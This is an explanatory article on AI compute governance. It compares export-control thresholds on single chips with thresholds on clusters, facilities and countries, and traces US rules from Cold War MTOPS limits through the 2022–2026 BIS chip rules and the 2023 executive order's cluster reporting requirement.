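# Cluster, country and facility thresholds for AI computing power as an alternative to limits on single chips

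## What can be limited: a chip, a cluster, a building or a country?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres and connect with fast networks. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic this hardware can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard case for regulating compute. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are very easy to copy once they are public.

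A government can limit the capacity of a single chip, or the total capacity of a cluster, a building or all the chips sent to one country. Since October 2022, United States export controls have worked mainly through per-device limits. If a chip's specification passes a set number, the exporter needs a licence, whether the order is for one chip or fifty thousand. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of very large clusters to report them; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), capped the computing power that exporters could ship to many countries. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, dropped the rule in May 2025, the month companies were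 due to start complying. Regulation by building exists mostly as proposals.

### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of operations done, for example in a whole training run, while FLOP/s measures how many a machine can do each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. The spellings are easy to confuse, since "teraFLOPS" on a chip's data sheet is a rate and "FLOPs" in writing on AI policy is usually a total. Legal texts tend to count operations on whole numbers (integer operations) as well as floating-point ones.

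The NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a reference point, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The executive order made developers report a model if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations (FLOP). Running at full speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to do that many operations, and 10,000 of them would take 117 days.

The figure of 990 trillion is a theoretical peak, the most the hardware could do by its specification if every arithmetic unit worked on every tick of the clock. Real clusters achieve less, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A cluster that ran at half its peak would take 234 days to finish the same run. Regulators use the peak anyway because anyone can calculate it from a specification before the machine is switched on, and because it does not depend on the skill of the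 owner's programmers. The drawback is that two clusters with equal peaks can do quite different amounts of useful work.

Peak performance depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number in a calculation. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but rounding coarser, and neural networks tolerate coarse rounding fairly well. An H100's peak number of operations per second is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

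Sparsity doubles the advertised figures again. It is a hardware shortcut that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero in networks where many of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA says it doubles the speed of standard operations in the Tensor Cores, the parts of the chip that do matrix arithmetic. The H100's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, but according to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, the figure is half as high without sparsity. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, the documentation for a university computing service, includes the same warning. A network without the right pattern of zeros gets no benefit, so the halved figure (the "dense" one) is the safer description of the chip.

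### One number for a chip

BIS deals with precision and sparsity together in a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the definition:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Most of the work in a neural network consists of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the widest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, using only the figures for dense matrices.

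NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 at 16 bits. Halving that to remove sparsity leaves 989.5 trillion operations, or about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, which most people round to 15,800. At 8 bits, the advertised figure is 3,958 trillion; half of that is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832 again. The speed doubles when the bit length halves, so nobody gains by quoting a different precision.

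The match does not hold at 64 bits, the precision that physicists and climate modellers often need. At that precision, the H100's Tensor Cores do 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of only 4,288. BIS puts data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its most tightly controlled class. The H100 would have fallen below that threshold if it were scored on its 64-bit arithmetic, which illustrates why BIS makes exporters use the highest TPP a chip reaches at any precision. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also fall into the top class if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

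US export controls continued to use total processing performance (TPP) after the diffusion rule ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, sets a TPP of 21,000 as the upper limit for chips that may get case-by-case review for export to China and Macau. It also limits memory bandwidth and requires applicants to state the speed of the chip's links to other chips. TPP measures only arithmetic, and a chip with a high TPP but slow memory will spend much of its time idle.

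Because TPP is a number, officials can add it up over many chips and limit the total quantity instead of the performance of each chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, as it stood in February 2025, let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without applying for a licence. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 1,700 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the same total peak performance as 1,700 H100s. It would also cover about 5,600 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

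### Why the network matters

A cluster is a group of machines networked closely enough to work on one computation. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of compute that one can view as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. The parts are usually in one data centre because communication over distance is less efficient.

The connection between chips matters so much because of how models are trained. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds in data, and an algorithm repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to improve them. When thousands of chips share the job, each handles its own slice of the data or part of the model. With ordinary methods, they have to exchange results before each new step can begin, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. NVIDIA gives the H100 a dedicated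 link to neighbouring chips that carries 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as its standard PCIe connection. Ten thousand H100s, each in a separate office, are far less useful for training a large model than ten thousand in one hall, even though their combined peak performance is the same.

A finished model can run on scattered hardware, because each reply to a user can come from a separate copy of the model, and one copy needs comparatively little hardware. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to running models, even though a single training run uses vastly more than a single reply. A rule that counts only tightly connected machines therefore targets training and can miss an equal amount of hardware that serves users from scattered sites.

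### Four places to put the number

| Unit | What the regulator counts | Who must comply | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | TPP of one device | The exporter or seller | At each sale or shipment |
| Cluster | Combined peak FLOP/s of machines on one fast network | The owner or operator | When capacity passes the number, and continuously after that |
| Facility | What one site contains or draws, in FLOP/s, chips or megawatts | The builder, then the operator | At construction, and continuously after that |
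| Country | Total TPP of the chips licensed for export there | Exporters | At each shipment, until the total runs out |

A chip rule requires the least information, since an exporter can check a chip's data sheet to see whether the rule covers it. A country ceiling is also applied at the point of sale, but somebody has to keep a running total across all the sellers, who are competitors and do not share their order books.

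Cluster and facility rules apply even after chips are sold. Chips bought legally in small lots from several suppliers can become a regulated cluster once someone wires them together, so the duty has to fall on the owner. It also has to be ongoing, because owners add, sell and move racks. Clusters and facilities overlap but are not the same, because one building can hold several separate clusters and a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

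A facility threshold can also be set in electrical power rather than computing operations. A July 2025 order meant to speed up permits (Federal Register, 2025) defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts per chip, 100 megawatts would power about 140,000 chips, not counting cooling and other equipment in the building.

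### Reporting triggers, caps and training runs

That example shows that where a threshold is set is a separate question from what happens to someone who passes it. A threshold can be a reporting trigger, which requires disclosure to the government, or a cap, which prohibits going any higher. The executive order set a reporting trigger for clusters. An owner who passed it had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power but could go on building. The diffusion rule's country allocation was a cap on the total TPP that BIS could license for one country.

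Licensing falls between them. A transaction is illegal until an agency approves it, so much depends on how the agency reviews applications. The January 2026 rule kept the licence requirement for H200-class chips bound for China but changed the review policy from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. For an exporter, that could matter more than a change in the threshold.

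Sastry and colleagues also separate reporting from caps, discussing compulsory reporting as a way to give governments visibility into AI development and caps as a way to enforce rules. One cap they consider is a physical restriction on chip-to-chip networking that would stop anyone from connecting too many chips. Setting a threshold too low does much more harm with a cap, which stops a data centre from being built, than with a reporting rule, which makes some companies file unnecessary forms. A crude measure is therefore easier to defend in a reporting rule. Reporting has its own risk, though, because a government file on the locations of large clusters would be an obvious target for spies.

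*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a similar argument about training compute. It recommends using the threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute tracks a model's capabilities only roughly.

Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, so a training-run threshold differs from a capacity threshold, which is measured in FLOP/s. The executive order had both. The European Union's AI Act has a training-run threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the model's developer must meet extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ten thousand H100s running at peak would reach that total in about 12 days.

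Thresholds on cluster capacity and on total training compute often apply to different companies. A cloud provider can own an enormous cluster and never train a model on it, while a developer can exceed 10^25 FLOP on rented machines without owning a chip. A modest cluster can also reach any total if it runs long enough, so a capacity limit slows the training of a large model but does not prevent it. Sastry and colleagues see the measures as complementary, because a cluster's specification shows which training runs it could carry out, which helps officials judge whether a developer's account is plausible.

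Capacity is easier to measure than training compute. It takes a data sheet, an agreed numerical precision and a count of the chips, which an inspector can make on site. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable to count, and there is no settled standard for what training compute includes. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, whereas the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data. Ansari points out that regulators in the United States and the EU have relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

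## Why count clusters instead of chips?

No single chip can train a large AI model in a useful amount of time, so developers use many chips together. Their total computing power depends on the number of chips and the performance of each, but a per-chip limit restricts only performance. A buyer who cannot get strong chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones instead. This does not get around a cluster threshold, because the regulator counts the combined computing power of all the chips.

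### Weaker chips in larger numbers

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, is a good example of the swap. It connects 384 of the Chinese company's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they can work as one machine. Its closest American counterpart at the time was NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) compared the two in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The speeds below are its figures for peak dense 16-bit performance, and the TPP scores are calculated from them.

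| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak per chip (trillion operations a second) | 780 | 2,500 |
| TPP per chip | 12,480 | 40,000 |
| Peak of the system (trillion operations a second) | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| TPP of the system | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

An Ascend 910C has less than a third of the peak performance of an NVIDIA chip, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as the NVIDIA rack, so it is about 1.7 times as powerful. A limit of 21,000 TPP per chip, the figure BIS chose in January 2026 for case-by-case review, would cover the NVIDIA rack but not the Huawei system, while a limit of 3.5 million TPP per connected system would cover only the Huawei system.

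The swap has drawbacks. Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as NVIDIA's. By SemiAnalysis's count, it also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. NVIDIA's system fits in one rack, so it can use copper cable instead. More parts mean more breakdowns. The larger system also probably falls further short of its peak figures, because more chips have to exchange results before each step of a training run.

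A chip limit on its own therefore mainly raises the cost of computing rather than preventing it. The size of the effect depends on the buyer. SemiAnalysis argued that China has electricity to spare. If so, the supply of chips matters more than the power bill, and the limit caps China's total computing power only if weaker chips are scarce too. CloudMatrix is better evidence of what engineers can build than of what a cluster threshold could prevent, because an American threshold would not have stopped a Chinese company from connecting chips it already held in China.

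American systems have been growing in the same way. NVIDIA's standard H100 server links eight chips at full speed, and the NVL72 links 72. The peak speed of a linked unit therefore rose from about 8,000 trillion operations a second to 180,000 trillion, a factor of nearly 23. Most of that increase came from linking nine times as many chips, which a regulator tracking only single chips would have missed. The chips themselves became about 2.5 times faster.

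### What a chip limit does well

A chip's specification is public because the maker wants to sell the chip. The owner cannot add arithmetic units to a finished chip, whereas anyone can add racks to a cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. They did not need to know anything about the buyer's other hardware.

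Even so, the first version of the measure was harder to apply than it looked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) multiplied bit length by trillions of operations a second without defining an operation. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS acknowledged the ambiguity in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and replaced the old measure with total processing performance (TPP). It had considered writing a practitioner's guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the rule instead.

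The greater weakness of a chip limit is that it ignores the size of the order, so it applies even to buyers who pose no plausible risk, such as a laboratory that wants a single H100. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that contain a single controlled chip. BIS refused, saying that exporters could then ship controlled chips abroad by building them into larger products.

Gaming hardware caused a similar problem. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the 4,800 threshold. In 2023 BIS created an exception for chips of that strength that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, but exporters to China still had to notify BIS in advance and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Weaker non-data-centre chips were exempt. Whether a chip counts as a data-centre chip therefore depends partly on how its maker markets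 it, which is much easier to change than the number of arithmetic units.

A cluster threshold exempts gamers and small laboratories. Sastry and colleagues recommend, as a safeguard, that any regulation of compute should exclude small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI, and concentrate on industrial-scale hardware. However, a cluster threshold requires the regulator to keep track of which chips each owner has connected.

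### Chip limits since 2022

Under the October 2022 BIS rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two conditions. Its performance score had to reach 4,800, for example through 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. It also had to exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes a second or more in both directions combined. Although the rule limited single chips, the second condition reflected a concern about clusters, since a chip with slow links is less useful as one of thousands.

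NVIDIA redesigned its chips to avoid meeting the second condition. The A100, its leading chip before the H100, had a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For China, NVIDIA made the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but cut the links to 400. It modified the H100, whose links run at 900, in the same way to make the H800. Both modified chips were legal to sell because they met only one of the two conditions, even though the H800's 16-bit arithmetic was as fast as the H100's.

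Engineers were able to work around the slower links. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a large model on 2,048 H800s. The company's engineers scheduled the work so that chips computed and exchanged data at the same time, which hid much of the delay. This shows that the bandwidth limit did not keep H800s out of serious training clusters, although one model from one company is not enough to show that the limit had no effect.

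In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test for a controlled chip to use TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The new definition has no bandwidth condition, though BIS said in a reply to commenters in the same document that it had kept the parameter.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
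| Top class | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Top class | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower class | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower class | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS added a density threshold because, as its preamble explains, buyers could purchase more of the smaller data-centre chips and combine them to equal a restricted one. For example, a designer could divide a chip of 810 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips of 270 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 1,600. Total performance would be unchanged, and each chip would be far below 4,800. But each would still have a density of 5.93, which keeps it in the top class. To get out of that class, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which would cost more.

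The method stops working below a TPP of 1,600, where density no longer matters. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each add up to 15,900, slightly more than an H100, yet the exporter needs no licence for any of them under this entry. BIS also controls whole computers, but only if at least one chip inside meets the top-class limit, so a rack of chips just under that limit falls outside that entry too, however many it contains.

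The A800 and H800 both fell into the top class because the speed of their links no longer counted. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had the same silicon area as the H100 (814 square millimetres) but a TPP of only 2,368, which gave it a density of 2.9. It fell into neither class because its TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and its density was just under the 3.2 threshold.

It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. Matching 10,000 H100s would therefore take about 67,000 H20s, which at 400 watts each would draw 27 megawatts instead of 7. This is a serious disadvantage for training a model. It matters less for running one, which often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 reads memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence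 for the H20 and for any chip with comparable memory or link bandwidth. By July the administration had said it would grant the licences.

BIS had found Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China, a problem that no chip specification can solve. The 2023 rule therefore also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to some buyers elsewhere with Chinese parent companies. Exporters now had to find out who owned the customer as well as check the chip's performance on a data sheet.

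In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes a second on the total memory bandwidth of chips eligible for case-by-case review, in addition to the ceiling of 21,000 TPP. It gave NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said in a BIS press release (2026) that controls should evolve with technology.

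A rule can define a chip far more precisely than it can define a cluster. For example, a related 25% tariff applies to chips within two narrow bands, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). One band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which fits the MI325X.

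BIS now requires independent testing instead of relying on the brochure. Before export to China, a laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples that it picks from each batch, and the exporter must explain any change in the specification since the product's launch. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so to qualify, chips made in Taiwan must enter the country before going on to China.

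Applicants must also certify that the Chinese customer will screen remote users of the chips, and that shipments will stay under a volume cap. For the chips closest to the ceiling, BIS now also wants to know what happens inside the customer's data centre, which a per-device limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The limits on whole computers

In 2023 a commenter pointed out that US export rules already had a performance limit for computers and asked which limit applied. BIS replied that the new entries concern a single chip, while the older entry, 4A003, describes the combined performance of several chips. Entry 4A003 is all that remains of a much larger system of controls.

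During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on computer sales to communist countries. In the 1980s they scored machines by a "processing data rate", and in 1991 they changed to composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate CTP, an exporter adjusted each processor's peak rate for the length of the numbers, counting a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the processors' adjusted rates, counting the fastest in full and discounting the others according to how well the machine connected them. This was a cluster measure of a sort, but it applied only to what one seller shipped as one machine.

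In the early 1990s a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, the close allies, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Africa, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limits depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, faced a near-embargo. The tier 3 limits then rose quickly.

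| Announced | Tier 3 licence threshold |
|---|---|
| January 1996 (in force) | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military buyers, 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years. Officials could hardly have held it down, because ordinary business computers kept passing each limit they set. Congress tried to slow the increases with a 1997 defence act, which made exporters notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries and required checks after delivery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put one of the increases into the regulations nine days after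 the president announced it.

Clustering was the other problem. In 1994, engineers working for NASA built a machine called Beowulf from 16 ordinary processors, standard network parts and free software, and many laboratories copied the idea. No single component of such a machine came near the export threshold. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The report concluded that controls on individual machines no longer kept countries of concern from getting the computing power they needed for military work, because they could link less powerful computers together. The technical experts the office consulted considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

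In August 2002, however, *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*, from the same office, found the president's justification for the increase to 190,000 inadequate. The two reports are compatible, because a threshold that clustering has undermined may need replacing, but the government still has to work out what a foreign military could do with the machines it releases.

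In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for Stanford University, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that a threshold makes sense only between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of machines so widely available that no government can control them. The upper bound is the minimum performance that an important military application requires. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no threshold makes sense. Clustering raises the lower bound, but more for some work than for other work, because a cluster of ordinary machines runs a calculation well if it splits into independent parts and poorly if the parts must constantly exchange results.

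The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, discussed eliminating MTOPS and the alternatives to it, including a measure in teraflops. Governments chose a new formula. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US law in April 2006:

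$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i \times R_i$$

$R_i$ is the peak rate of each processor on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations a second. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers. The result is in weighted teraflops.

The APP threshold began at 0.75 weighted teraflops. Governments agreed to raise it to 1.5 at a Wassenaar meeting in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and the president reported the change to Congress in February 2011. By the autumn of 2023 the threshold was 70. Thresholds set in APP become outdated as computers get faster, as those set in MTOPS did. APP is also a poor guide to AI hardware because it does not count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI chips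 mostly use.

### A supercomputer by volume

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a threshold for whole systems alongside the chip limits. It defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or at least 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The volume equals that of 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, standing on 6,400 square feet of floor. BIS allows for empty space between racks and for systems that occupy adjacent floors.

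The definition triggers an end-use control, under which exporters need a licence for a range of goods, including some that would not otherwise need one, if they know the goods will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS had in mind China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors and circuit boards. BIS believed the machines were used for nuclear weapons work, so in 2015 it put the university on a list of restricted buyers. The 2022 definition can cover a supercomputer even if its builder is not on any such list.

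An H100 does 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them meet the definition of a supercomputer. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they would fill 47 racks, well within the definition's volume limit. Whether DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s qualify is less clear. NVIDIA had cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations a second, so the cluster reaches only about 2 petaflops at that precision. At 32 bits each chip does about 67 trillion, for a total of 137 petaflops, still short of the 200 required. But the definition is unclear on whether to count TF32, a format that NVIDIA's chips store in 32 bits but multiply at lower precision. Counting it would put the total far above 200 petaflops.

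A cluster that trained one of the best-known Chinese models may not have legally counted as a supercomputer, because BIS wrote its definition in the units used for nuclear and engineering simulation, where 64-bit arithmetic is normal. The definition also has a volume limit, which an owner with good optical links can avoid by spreading the same machines through a larger building until no space of 41,600 cubic feet contains enough of them to qualify.

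Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows at the time of sale. A seller who ships 200 chips to a distributor may not know that they will end up among 2,000. BIS expected 1,600 additional licence applications a year from the chip and computer entries, and five from the section with the supercomputer control. Those forecasts suggest that BIS itself saw the system threshold as a backstop. The threshold was still in the regulations when BIS amended the section in January 2026.

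### How far the old lesson applies

One important objection to MTOPS also applies to scoring AI chips individually. Officials in the 1990s measured each machine as it left the seller and could not see what buyers assembled afterwards, and officials who score each chip cannot see this either. The problem may be worse for AI training than it was for much of the old military work, because developers have worked for years on dividing training among thousands of chips, and companies sell fast networks for that purpose.

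A Beowulf builder could use processors from the office computer market, which nobody could have restricted without shutting down trade in computers generally. AI accelerators, by contrast, are a specialised product with very few makers. The lower bound in the 1995 study rose with office computers, but it now rises when Huawei makes more chips or when BIS allows weaker chips to be sold without a limit on their number.

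Size also affects whether a regulator can find a cluster. In 2000, a cluster of sixteen processors fitted in a corner of a laboratory. A threshold on clusters was impractical then, because a government would have had to search every university to count them. A cluster large enough to train a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. A regulator has a reasonable chance of finding one, which makes it practical to put the threshold on the cluster itself.

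## What did the 2023 executive order ask owners of large clusters to report?

Executive Order 14110 put a threshold on the cluster in October 2023. In section 4.2 of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report it to the government. A cluster counted if it met four conditions:

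- All its machines were in a single data centre.
- A data-centre network of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them, directly or through one another.
- Its theoretical maximum capacity was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second.
- That capacity was "for training AI".

Under the first condition, a company with data centres in two cities had two clusters, however fast the fibre between them, and had to report each one only if it reached 10^20 operations per second by itself.

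The second condition requires machines to be "transitively" connected, which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C count as connected. Without that word, very few machines would have qualified together, because servers in a data centre usually connect through switches, not by a cable from each one to every other. The required speed is about one seventy-second of what an H100's links to its neighbours in the same server can carry, but far faster than an ordinary office network. The condition therefore excludes scattered computers without singling out the best AI clusters.

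At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, 10^20 operations a second takes about 101,000 chips, though the order specifies no precision.

The words "for training AI" may describe the arithmetic, so that owners count the speed their machines reach on the calculations used in training. They may instead describe the purpose, in which case a company could leave out a cluster that only answers users' requests. Under the second reading, the duty to report would depend on the owner's plans, which can change quickly because the same chips can both train models and answer requests.

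The four conditions were a stopgap until the Secretary of Commerce set her own. She was supposed to do so after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update the conditions regularly.

### Disclosure without a cap

Owners had to report at least the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster, but they did not need permission to build one. Developers of large models had to disclose much more, including their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

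The order required whoever held or was building a large cluster to report it. If a developer trained a model on rented chips, the developer reported the model and the cloud provider reported the cluster. The minimum information required did not include the type of chip, the number of chips or the customers, so an official would have had little to check the reported total computing power against.

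The part of section 4.2 about foreign customers of American cloud companies uses the same four conditions, but it rested on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Biden asked Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own test, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the four conditions. Because both were required, a model could pass 10^26 operations without counting. Ten thousand H100s reach that total after 117 days at full speed, but they have only a tenth of the required capacity, so a model trained on them would not have counted.

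### What the Defense Production Act allows

The order based the cluster reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The law is best known for securing supplies, as when President Trump used it to get companies to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The law firm Covington pointed out in its summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), that the order identified no specific authority within the Act. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that the order relied mainly on section 705, because its phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording.

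Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as he considers necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS has mostly used it to survey particular industries. According to Bullock and colleagues, the last such assessment of the AI sector was in 1994.

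Section 705 lets officials collect information but not forbid a cluster or limit its size, so a reporting duty was about as far as Commerce could go under it. The information must also serve the purposes of the Act, whose definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials must keep what companies submit confidential unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to national defence. The section also allows inspections, but neither the order nor BIS's later proposal provided for any.

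### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. On 26 January BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said that day that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety results. Bullock and colleagues found that the department had released no further details by July.

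BIS chose the survey's recipients based on their models, so a cloud company that owned a very large cluster but trained no large model of its own might never have received it. The little that is known about the questions also concerns models. In comments later that year, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked BIS to refine its questions on performance benchmarks, "pauses" in development and the role of outside evaluators (SIIA, 2024).

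The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, so an American company could have had to report a cluster in Norway. A foreign company that held a cluster in Virginia directly, instead of through an American subsidiary, would apparently not have had to report it.

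The proposed cycle had four steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS if it was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a qualifying cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Training runs of more than 10^26 operations went into the same notice.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it after hearing from BIS. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification, unless it obtained an extension.
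4. In each of the seven quarters after its last notice, a company with no new activity would have to affirm that fact. After seven affirmations in a row it could stop filing until it had something new to report.

Suppose the rule had been in force and a company planned to acquire a qualifying cluster in September 2025. Its April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October, so the cluster would have appeared in both the April and July notices. The October notice would have recorded the acquisition. If the company did nothing further, it would have sent affirmations from January 2026 until July 2027. Because each notice covers plans for the next six months and notices are due every three, BIS would normally have been notified of a planned cluster twice before the company acquired it.

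The proposal was much vaguer about what BIS would ask next. The regulation lists the topics that its questions must cover, and all of them are about models except a catch-all for national security concerns. The three facts about clusters that Biden's order asked for appear only in the preamble. BIS's brief reason for asking about hardware was closer to industrial planning than to safety regulation. It said the government needed to know how many companies had the machines to develop such models so that it could decide whether to stimulate development.

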